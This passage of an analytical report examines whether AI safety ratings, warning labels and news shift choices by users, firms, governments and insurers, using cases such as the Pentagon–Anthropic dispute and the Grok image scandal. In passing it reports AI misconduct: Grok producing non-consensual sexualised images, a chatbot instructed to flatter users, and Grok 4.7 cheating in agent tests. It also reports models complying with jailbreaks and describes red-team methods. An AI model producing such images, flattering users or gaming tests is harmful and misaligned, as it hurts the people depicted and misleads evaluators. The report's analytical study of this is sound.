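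Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The label could save them at most 15 coins, but those who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7, compared with 13.6 among those who hadn't. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people who refused the AI seemed to have more to gain from making it safe.

The bids are weak evidence that people would pay for safety. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so the average AI user bid about 35 cents. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, and some who were unsure may have chosen a number near the middle. They also bid about as much to avoid the lottery as to avoid a leak, so they may have been paying to avoid an uncertain charge rather than to protect their privacy. Unlike any AI safety rating, the label was completely reliable.

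### Liking a label and acting on it

Many people say they like the idea of AI labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The labels covered a model's performance and energy use. One person said the label looked like one on a washing machine in a shop, and another said it would help them decide immediately. But the participants had answered an advertisement about AI labels, and none of them had to choose or pay for a model.

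Studies of whether labels increase trust have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one experiment in which a trust label for AI increased users' trust and another that found no such effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill, but the word made no significant difference to how they judged the scenarios. A rater's badge with a friendly name could therefore make people feel better about a product without helping them judge it.

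Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to treat whatever a person had done as reasonable, then had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with it. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

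The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot. They also lowered people's stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. A drop of 0.15 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. Everyone used the same chatbot and had no alternative to switch to, so the drop is in stated intention rather than actual choice.

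The warnings did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. They may still have had a small effect on how sure people were. But by the standard the researchers had set in advance, the results rule out even a small improvement in willingness to make amends from the strongest warning. A warning label might therefore drive some users away from a flattering chatbot while doing little for those who keep using it.

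*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), tested whether people want more flattery. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with someone else. Before some decisions, they talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to flatter them more. They then chose whether to use the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that their choice could take effect.

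People found the more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last result is weak. This gives some reason to doubt that the most flattering chatbot would get the best app store ratings. But the ordinary chatbot was already flattering and gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite two studies in which people preferred flattering AI to AI that challenged them, so users may like some flattery but not an unlimited amount.

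Talking to the ordinary chatbot still brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it. If so, regular users would learn little from a general warning, which might help explain why the banners had so little effect on how people judged their own behaviour.

### Claude and ChatGPT after the Pentagon dispute

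On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on military use, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, while people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

News reports often quoted a 295% jump in ChatGPT uninstalls. The figure comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a post for the app data company Sensor Tower. It means that almost four times as many people in the US removed the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show what share of users left, which could have been small. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous month.

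ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Some of this drop may have been a normal weekend dip, since Lee also reports that daily users were only 2% lower than the week before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday, and five-star reviews halved. The app had hardly changed overnight, so many of the one-star reviewers were probably protesting against the company. User ratings can reflect a developer's conduct when it becomes big news, even though users can't see most safety problems in the app.

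Claude was already rising in the US App Store rankings before the dispute. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) reports that it was 131st at the end of January and sixth midway through the week Anthropic lost the contract. According to 9to5Mac, Claude first entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl ad about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app data company, attributes Claude's success mainly to a better product and campaigns to get people to install it, but also notes that downloads accelerated as the dispute became public. The news probably explains much of the final jump to first place, but not the climb from 131st to sixth.

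The people who switched may not have been thinking about safety either. President Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some critics of OpenAI pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump group. Axios also reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits with OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted, so someone who cared only about how the military would use AI might have seen little difference between the two companies.

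Claude soon lost the top spot on the chart. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (2026) reported on 9 March that ChatGPT was back in first place. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile announced plans to amend the Pentagon contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. This may have calmed some critics.

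However, the number of Claude users kept growing for months. The table shows Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps. The January shares of ChatGPT and Grok come from Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, and the other figures come from Apptopia's briefs for March, April and May.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | 15.2% |
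| February | about 4% | 42% | 15.3% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | not given |

ChatGPT's share fell by about three percentage points in February, before the dispute had much effect on use, and by about three more in March. It had been falling since the previous summer, so the monthly figures show no clear loss from the boycott. Claude gained about six points in March, much more than in February. But a free app that impresses new users can keep growing after the news that attracted them has faded, and these figures can't separate that growth from the effect of the news.

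According to Apptopia's September brief, Claude's daily users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4% by August. Its US downloads in August were 57% below their March high. Claude's share was 14.4%, though Apptopia had by then added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowers every other app's share.

Many of the newcomers kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia's June brief reports that 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. Only 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude, a much smaller share because ChatGPT had far more users. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), based on a survey from just before the dispute peaked, found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude.

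People who use both apps may still have partly switched from one to the other. Apptopia's July brief compared how long people spent in their old chatbot app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT afterwards. In the other three combinations Apptopia checked, including Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app. Someone who adds a second model may therefore use AI more overall, so downloading a safer model doesn't necessarily reduce their use of the other one.

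Apptopia also estimates that 86% of chatbot app users in the second quarter regularly used only one, with regular use defined as opening an app at least five times in a month. Most people therefore did not compare models by using several side by side. These figures exclude people who use a chatbot only in a web browser or through their employer's software.

### Grok during the image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The images mainly harmed the people in the photographs, who had not chosen to use Grok.

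Grok gained users while this was happening. News reports gave two figures for its share of the US market in January, both from Apptopia. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) first reported a share of 15.2% on 3 February, and Blacker's brief gives the same figure, up from 12% in December. Ten days later, Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported a rise from 14% to 17.8%. The higher figure seems to be Grok's share of the top three apps, and 15.2% its share of a larger group. Reuters' January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and dividing Apptopia's original shares by the total for those three apps produces almost exactly the same numbers.

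Grok's share rose unusually fast in January 2026, by about three points. It had grown by an average of just under one point a month in 2025, from 1.6% in January to 12% in December. Daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, according to *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

Some people may have downloaded Grok to make images that other chatbots refused to make. Others may have become curious after seeing it in the news, or may not have heard about the scandal. Kantrowitz notes that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, but so were 78% of Claude's, so the figure is little help in explaining why people chose Grok. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth. Promotion could easily explain a steady rise over the year, but it would explain the January jump only if it became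 more effective that month. The scandal may have made it more effective, since every public image showed other X users what Grok could do.

Grok's growth did not last. Its downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Social Media Today. These seem to be worldwide figures, so they can't be compared directly with Apptopia's US shares. In the US, Grok kept its share in February and began losing it in March. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Similarweb ranked Grok second among chatbot apps worldwide by daily users in January and fifth in April.

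Some people may have left Grok because it had become harder to misuse, rather than as a delayed reaction to the scandal. X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users to limit misuse, and Social Media Today suggests that this made people less interested. However, Reuters found in February that the chatbot still produced such images on request, even though X had stopped Grok's public account from posting them. Competition is another plausible cause of the decline. The share of Grok users who also used Claude rose to 11.1% in May, nearly three times its January level.

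By June, Grok's US share was 8.7% in an Apptopia comparison that included Meta AI. Apptopia found that the people leaving were mostly casual users, so heavy users who had come for the images may have stayed. To find out, researchers would need to know what the remaining users asked Grok to do, which app data don't include.

### From news to scores

The two episodes suggest that safety news can coincide with large shifts of users toward or away from safer chatbots. Many people tried the chatbot whose maker had refused to loosen its limits after the Pentagon dispute, and more people tried the one producing harmful images during the image scandal. A rater can't assume that publicity about a dangerous product will make it less popular, particularly if the publicity describes something some people want.

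Neither episode involved a safety rating, and users may respond differently to one. The Pentagon story involved two rival companies, a president and an obvious alternative app, and it filled social media for days. A new edition of a safety index compares many companies on dozens of measures and may never reach most chatbot users. But somebody choosing a model six months later, after the headlines have gone, can still look up the score.

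No published study appears to have measured how many people use an AI model before and after it receives a safety grade. Ordinary usage figures are a poor substitute. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's grade from D to F and left Anthropic's at C+. In August, Grok's US downloads rose by 16.6% and Claude's daily users fell by 7%. These figures don't show that the grades caused either change, because xAI released a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August, and Claude's use had been declining since June.

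A better test would resemble the 2012 Medicare letters, but with recipients chosen at random. A phone maker or app store could show some chatbot users their app's safety grade beside its rivals' grades, and show the others nothing. Researchers could compare the two groups' app use a few months later to see how many people switched because of the grade and how many only added a second app. With the users' consent, they could also ask what people used each chatbot for, to learn whether those who switched were people whose use could do much harm.

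## How firms and governments use safety scores to choose models

An organisation takes longer than an individual to change AI models because it must end contracts and adapt software, and several people have a say in the choice.

When a firm buys a model, its engineers typically start with a shortlist of models that are good enough and affordable, often from those their cloud supplier already sells, and try a few on the firm's own work. Lawyers and security staff then check the contract, including where the data will be stored and which uses the developer forbids. A model with a low safety score may never get tested if the engineers use the score to draw up the shortlist. If the security staff look up the score after everyone else has settled on a model, only an alarming result is likely to change the decision.

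A manager who chooses a well-rated model can cite the rating in their defense if something goes wrong, even if the rating measured something unrelated to the failure. Suppliers try to leave responsibility with the buyer. Microsoft, for example, tells customers to run their own safety evaluations on every model they use, including those Microsoft has evaluated itself.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

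Microsoft sells access to models from many developers through Foundry, its platform for firms that build AI applications. In June 2025 it began ranking these models by safety as well as quality, cost and speed. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) recommends the ranking especially for fields such as health care, education and finance.

The ranking uses HarmBench, a public collection of prompts that ask for harmful content in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violations. Microsoft gives the prompts to each model and uses HarmBench's evaluators to judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produce harmful content. For example, a model that complies with 12 of 400 prompts has a rate of 3%.

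Customers can also see separate rankings for three groups of HarmBench prompts and for two other tests. One measures how well a model recognises hate speech, and the other measures its knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker. More knowledge counts as worse on the second test, so a model can rank badly even if it would refuse to share that information.

A chart plots each model's quality against its attack success rate. Customers can use it to find the safest model at a given level of quality, or the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold.

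| Model | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.86 | 12% |
| L | 0.82 | 4% |
| M | 0.70 | 1% |

A buyer who wants the best model with a rate of no more than 5% will choose L, and one who accepts up to 15% will choose K. A buyer who wants the safest model with a quality of at least 0.65 will choose M. If L's developer cut the model's rate from 4% to 2%, none of the three would change their choice, so the developer would gain none of the other buyers. The 5% threshold treats both rates alike, much as insurers' capital rules treated all bonds in a category alike.

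Microsoft's later documentation still describes the leaderboard as a preview and explains what the main ranking leaves out. The testers use HarmBench's prompts as written, without trying to trick the model, so "attack success rate" suggests a tougher test than the one they run. A model could score well and still comply when a user disguises the same request as fiction. The testers also switch off Foundry's safety filters, so a customer who keeps them on may have a safer product than the score suggests. None of the safety tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

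Microsoft has used its own standard for responsible AI to evaluate the models it sells directly. It has not evaluated the other models on the platform, which include Anthropic's models and open models hosted by Hugging Face and Fireworks AI. The leaderboard also gives priority to models that Microsoft sells directly. A cautious buyer may prefer a model that Microsoft has checked, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in that preference. A missing evaluation is not evidence that a model is unsafe, and Anthropic has the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's index.

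Customers can test their finished application with another Microsoft tool, in which one AI model writes attacks and a second grades the application's answers. This test should be more useful to them than the leaderboard because it includes their own filters and instructions. However, the tool works best in English, and its grades agreed with human judgements less often for violence and hate than for sexual content and self-harm.

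Neither Liu's post nor the documentation reports any effect on sales. Microsoft could measure one, since it can see which models its customers use each month. It could show the safety ranking to a random half of new customers, compare the two groups' choices, and check whether banks and hospitals responded more than firms with less at stake.

### What business buyers respond to

Most earlier research on how businesses choose AI models relied on surveys. Buyers may tell a surveyor that safety matters and then choose on price, so usage records are better evidence. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers,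 so its market shares don't represent all businesses.

Price mattered when the products were nearly identical, as when several companies hosted the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host raised its price by 1%, use of that host fell by about 1.1%. Part of this drop may have been automatic, because OpenRouter can send requests to cheaper hosts.

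The hosts offer the same model, so buyers give up little or no safety by choosing the cheapest. This estimate therefore doesn't show how much buyers would pay for safety. In terms of the earlier rule for choosing between models A and B, the study measures how buyers respond to Δp when the safety gap g is close to zero.

Buyers were much less sensitive to price when choosing between open and closed models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones that did equally well on ability tests, yet they accounted for a minority of use on OpenRouter. Their share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy, reputation and customer support. Concern about safety could be another reason, but the study included no safety scores.

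The prices buyers paid don't seem to follow exposure either. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, and $0.16 for legal work. A mistake in legal work can do more damage than a badly placed web page, but the cheaper models may have been good enough for those legal tasks, and more expensive models aren't always safer.

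Firms on Azure tended to settle on one model. The share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were experimenting with the others. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so the figures partly reflect limited choice.

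Buyers changed models often in 2025. None of OpenRouter's ten most used models in December had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. A firm that upgrades like this may not compare suppliers again, and it may move to the new model before any rater has tested it. To influence such firms, raters would have to publish results close to the release date.

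xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 quickly became popular on OpenRouter after its release in August 2025. It displaced Anthropic's models as programmers' first choice, although most of its initial use seems to have been additional, since use of other models did not drop immediately. The Future of Life Institute had given xAI a D the month before. Many of the programmers may not have known about the grade, but their choice shows that a company with a poor one can win business users if it offers a model they like.

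Researchers could test the effect of a rating directly with OpenRouter's daily usage figures. They could measure use of the models in Gray Swan's tracker before and after its launch on 1 December 2026, and compare models that did surprisingly well with models that did surprisingly badly. They would need to leave out models whose price changed or whose developer released a successor in the same weeks.

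### Grok for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for the whole US government. In September 2025, GSA announced that each federal agency could have 18 months of Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents, with help from xAI's engineers. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) reports that competitors made similar offers, and describes such offers as a way to draw agencies into more expensive contracts later. The low price therefore removed an obstacle to trying Grok, but gave agencies little reason to choose it over its rivals.

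An earlier deal had fallen through. FedScoop cites a Wired report in which two people said they believed GSA had dropped it because of content Grok had produced. GSA responded that a model's absence did not mean the agency had rejected it. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, GSA's safety team then tested Grok and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines.

A later assessment was much less favourable. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a report that a GSA team sent to senior officials. The team found that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too willing to carry out harmful requests when it had no extra safeguards. The two assessments may be compatible, since they could have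 used different settings, and a model can meet an agency's guidelines but do worse than its competitors.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models. Grok was missing from it, largely because of safety concerns, according to people who spoke to the Journal. GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo, and it appeared on the website while Grok was still unavailable. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok on schedule.

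The National Security Agency found in a classified review in November 2024 that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Staff under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, also wrote memos about Grok's safety. Johnson later resigned, partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought.

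On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had lowered the grade of xAI, which makes Grok, to F. Both products had passed the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 check, but that check concerns the secure storage of sensitive but unclassified data, so a model can pass it and still help a user with a harmful request.

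Approval did not make Grok popular with civilian agencies. Reuters reviewed more than 400 uses of AI for which the government's 2025 records named a supplier.

| Developer | Named uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, including Microsoft products built on its models | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

Grok was available for only the last few months of 2025, so it had less time than its rivals to win users. The records also leave out the Pentagon, and many entries don't name a supplier. Still, xAI later lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot did not meet the department's requirements, according to one person familiar with the matter.

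Safety may not have been the main reason for the low numbers. A Pentagon source told Reuters that staff at its research agency preferred other models partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". The Journal reports that officials found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Buyers who want a model for this purpose may prefer one that refuses less, whatever its safety score.

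In these cases, the specialists who identified the problems did not make the final decision. Their warnings seem to have influenced some individual offices, but not the officials who set policy. The warnings were also internal, so members of Congress and rival bidders could not cite them until they leaked. A published score would be easier to cite, though officials can ignore that too. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that existing federal guidance already requires the government to suspend Grok until it completes a full safety review.

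A minimum score written into purchasing rules would make such warnings harder to ignore, because officials would have to change the rule or grant an exception to buy a model that scored lower. FAR.AI has proposed that governments require its safety standard, which would have this effect. This would work only if the government wanted to limit its own choices, and the dispute with Anthropic gives reason to doubt that.

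### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses. Such limits make Claude less useful to a buyer that wants a model without them, and a better safety score may not make up for that. By that reasoning, the Pentagon made an ordinary purchasing decision when it chose another supplier.

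In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government created this category to address the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system or use it to spy (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Among the Pentagon's contractors, Lockheed Martin said it would look to other model suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

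The designation penalized contractors for using Claude, just as a bond rule places the penalty F on low-rated bonds. But Claude's developer had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a contractor that valued safety might have to choose a model from a lower-rated developer to keep its military work.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but barred it from punishing Anthropic more widely, for example by telling contractors to end unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

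In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

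The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's conditions of use, which most safety tests don't measure, so the dispute doesn't show that it dislikes well-rated models. According to the Journal, the military had until then relied more on Claude than on Grok because many in the industry considered Claude more reliable. A company's willingness to refuse a powerful customer may matter for safety, but the company can lose that customer and others who depend on that customer.

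### What insurers could do

Insurers could give firms a financial reason to choose safer models by offering them lower premiums, as some do for homeowners with burglar alarms. In 2026, however, the industry's main question was whether ordinary business policies should cover AI at all. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes, and that most clients haven't checked whether they are still covered.

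Insurers and brokers disagree about these exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad ones could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Line, chief underwriting officer of the insurer CFC, argues that insurers must adapt their cover to how AI is changing businesses (*CFC CUO on why excluding AI is not an option*, 2026).

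Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought special AI policies to fill the gap. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but the head of the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty also expects sales to be difficult. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that businesses recognise the risk but may not pay for cover until they see real losses.

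A general insurance exclusion for AI applies whichever model a firm uses, so it doesn't reward a good safety score. It may still affect the choice of model by making the firm pay for its own failures. Suppose a failure would cost a firm $10,000 in compensation and its insurer would pay $9,000 of that. Cutting the yearly chance of failure by one percentage point would save the firm an average of $10 a year with insurance and $100 without it. Losing cover therefore gives the firm ten times as much financial reason to choose a safer model, but only if it knows that it has lost its cover.

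An insurer that did cover AI could restore this incentive through its premiums. If model A's failure rate is four percentage points lower than model B's, an insurer that pays $9,000 per failure would save an average of $360 a year on a customer that uses A. If it passed on $250 of that as a discount, the customer would more than recover A's net extra cost of $200 in the earlier example, so even a customer with no interest in safety would choose A.

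Some specialist insurers may already consider which model a customer uses, but the exclusions and warnings described above concern AI in general. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build a working market for AI insurance. Without such a market, few firms will get a discount for choosing a safer model.

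To offer a discount for using a model with a better safety score, an insurer would need to know that better scores mean fewer or smaller claims. For each claim, it would have to record the model and version involved, the filters around it and the task it was doing. Developers replace models so often that the insurer might have few claims for any one version before customers moved to the next. A flaw in one popular model could also lead many customers to claim at once, which would make insurers cautious about covering that model even if its average failure rate were low.

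## Who is left with the low-rated models and who bears the harm

A purchasing rule or an insurance discount can move adopters to a safer model only if they can get one. People and firms end up with low-rated models for four main reasons. Some never see the score. Some can't afford a better-rated model or are in a place where its developer doesn't offer it. Some know the risk and accept it because they want privacy, control or a more useful model. Others want weak safeguards so that they can do harm.

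Nobody seems to have counted the people in these groups. Usage data record which models people use but rarely why, and one person can belong to several groups. For example, a student in Cuba whose phone came with DeepSeek may never have seen a safety score, and might be unable to use an American chatbot even if they had.

### Users who never made a choice

ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincided with its being a default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. People who use a chatbot that came with their phone probably haven't compared safety scores first, though this pattern doesn't prove that they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

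Customers of deployers and employees who use whatever model their employer's software contains are in a similar position. Developers' records don't show how many such people there are, because one deployer's account can serve thousands of customers. Researchers could ask a random sample of AI users which model they used last and whether they had ever seen a rating of it, though many would probably not know which model they had used.

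### Does a safer model cost more?

Price is an obvious reason to stay with a low-rated model, but safety scores don't follow prices closely. The security company F5 ranks models by how well they withstand common attempts to trick them into harmful answers. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* in November 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 came second with 94.61, ahead of Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, with 92.30. The two-point gap may mean little, but a small model can evidently do about as well on this test as the largest ones.

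The leaderboard lists only the ten best models, so it doesn't show how many cheap models score badly. A high rank also doesn't prove that a model is safe in general. Grok 4.7 ranked third even though it cheated in half of its runs on Gray Swan's test of agents.

Expensive models can also have weak safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attacked four leading commercial models, and two did badly.

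In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared safety and cost more directly in an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and several US models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Yet one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for work of similar quality. The 8% figure covers several US models, so the cheaper one may have had a higher or lower rate. Still, it isn't clear that buyers who paid for use had to pay more for safety.

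DeepSeek's next generation was more competitive on price. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in price and ability, on seven tests. DeepSeek cost less on five of them. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The evaluation did not cover safeguards.

Which model is cheaper depends on the task, because developers charge different rates for new input, stored input that a model rereads, and output. The first three rows of the table give prices per million tokens. The last two are worked examples that assume both models use the same number of tokens.

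| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Read 100,000 new tokens, write 10,000 | $0.21 | $0.12 |
| Reread 1 million stored tokens, read 20,000 new ones, write 20,000 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

An office that summarises long documents would save money with the American model, while an agent that keeps rereading its own notes would be cheaper to run on DeepSeek.

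DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash is even cheaper. The programmer Simon Willison gives its price as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and points to a chart in which several models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much per task.

Suppose a clinic uses 10 million tokens of new input and 2 million of output a month. At list prices it would pay $1.94 for V4 Flash and $16.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If GPT-5.4 mini were the safer model, choosing it would cost the clinic less than $15 extra a month. A firm whose agents used a thousand times as many tokens would pay more than $14,000 extra a month. So the price difference is mainly a problem for very heavy users and for people who can't pay anything.

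The average price per token on OpenRouter's marketplace also fell by 84% between early January and late November, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Part of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models and from agents rereading stored text, so individual models did not necessarily become 84% cheaper. If both prices in the clinic's example fell by that much, the safer model's extra cost would fall to $2.33 a month.

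Lower prices may help heavy users less. Paid use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold over the period and spending grew 8.4-fold, so customers paid more in total even though each token became cheaper. A firm with a larger bill can save more by choosing a cheap model with a poor safety score.

### When the better model is out of reach

People without a credit card may be unable to pay for a chatbot even when the price is very low. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread partly to its free chatbot, which needs no card or subscription. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, people used it two to four times as much as in other regions. Few people used it in North America and Europe, or in Israel and South Korea, where other chatbots already met local needs.

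US services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest, so people there could hardly switch to an American model because of a safety score. In Africa, Chinese companies also promoted DeepSeek through partnerships with telecom firms, and some users may have chosen it because of this promotion rather than because they couldn't afford anything else.

Microsoft calculated these shares from data its own software collects. It also sells competing products and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek, so it isn't a neutral observer. A large share of a small market may still be few people, and ClickOrlando notes that AI use was low in both Belarus and Cuba.

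More people in poorer countries will probably face this choice soon. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP. If newcomers start with whichever capable chatbot is free, the safety of free chatbots will matter more than the safety of the best ones that people pay for.

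Free chatbots aren't necessarily low-rated, since American companies offer them too. But free users don't always get the model that raters tested. For a time, GPT-3.5 was the best model in the free version of ChatGPT. It scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI later gave to everyone, scored 75. The exam tests ability, but the models' safeguards may have differed too. Raters could sign up for free accounts and test the models those accounts provide.

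People who can't get the best-rated closed models could still use a rating to choose among the models they can get. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate safety chart for open-weight models. A university in Minsk would find that comparison more useful than a ranking led by products it can't buy.

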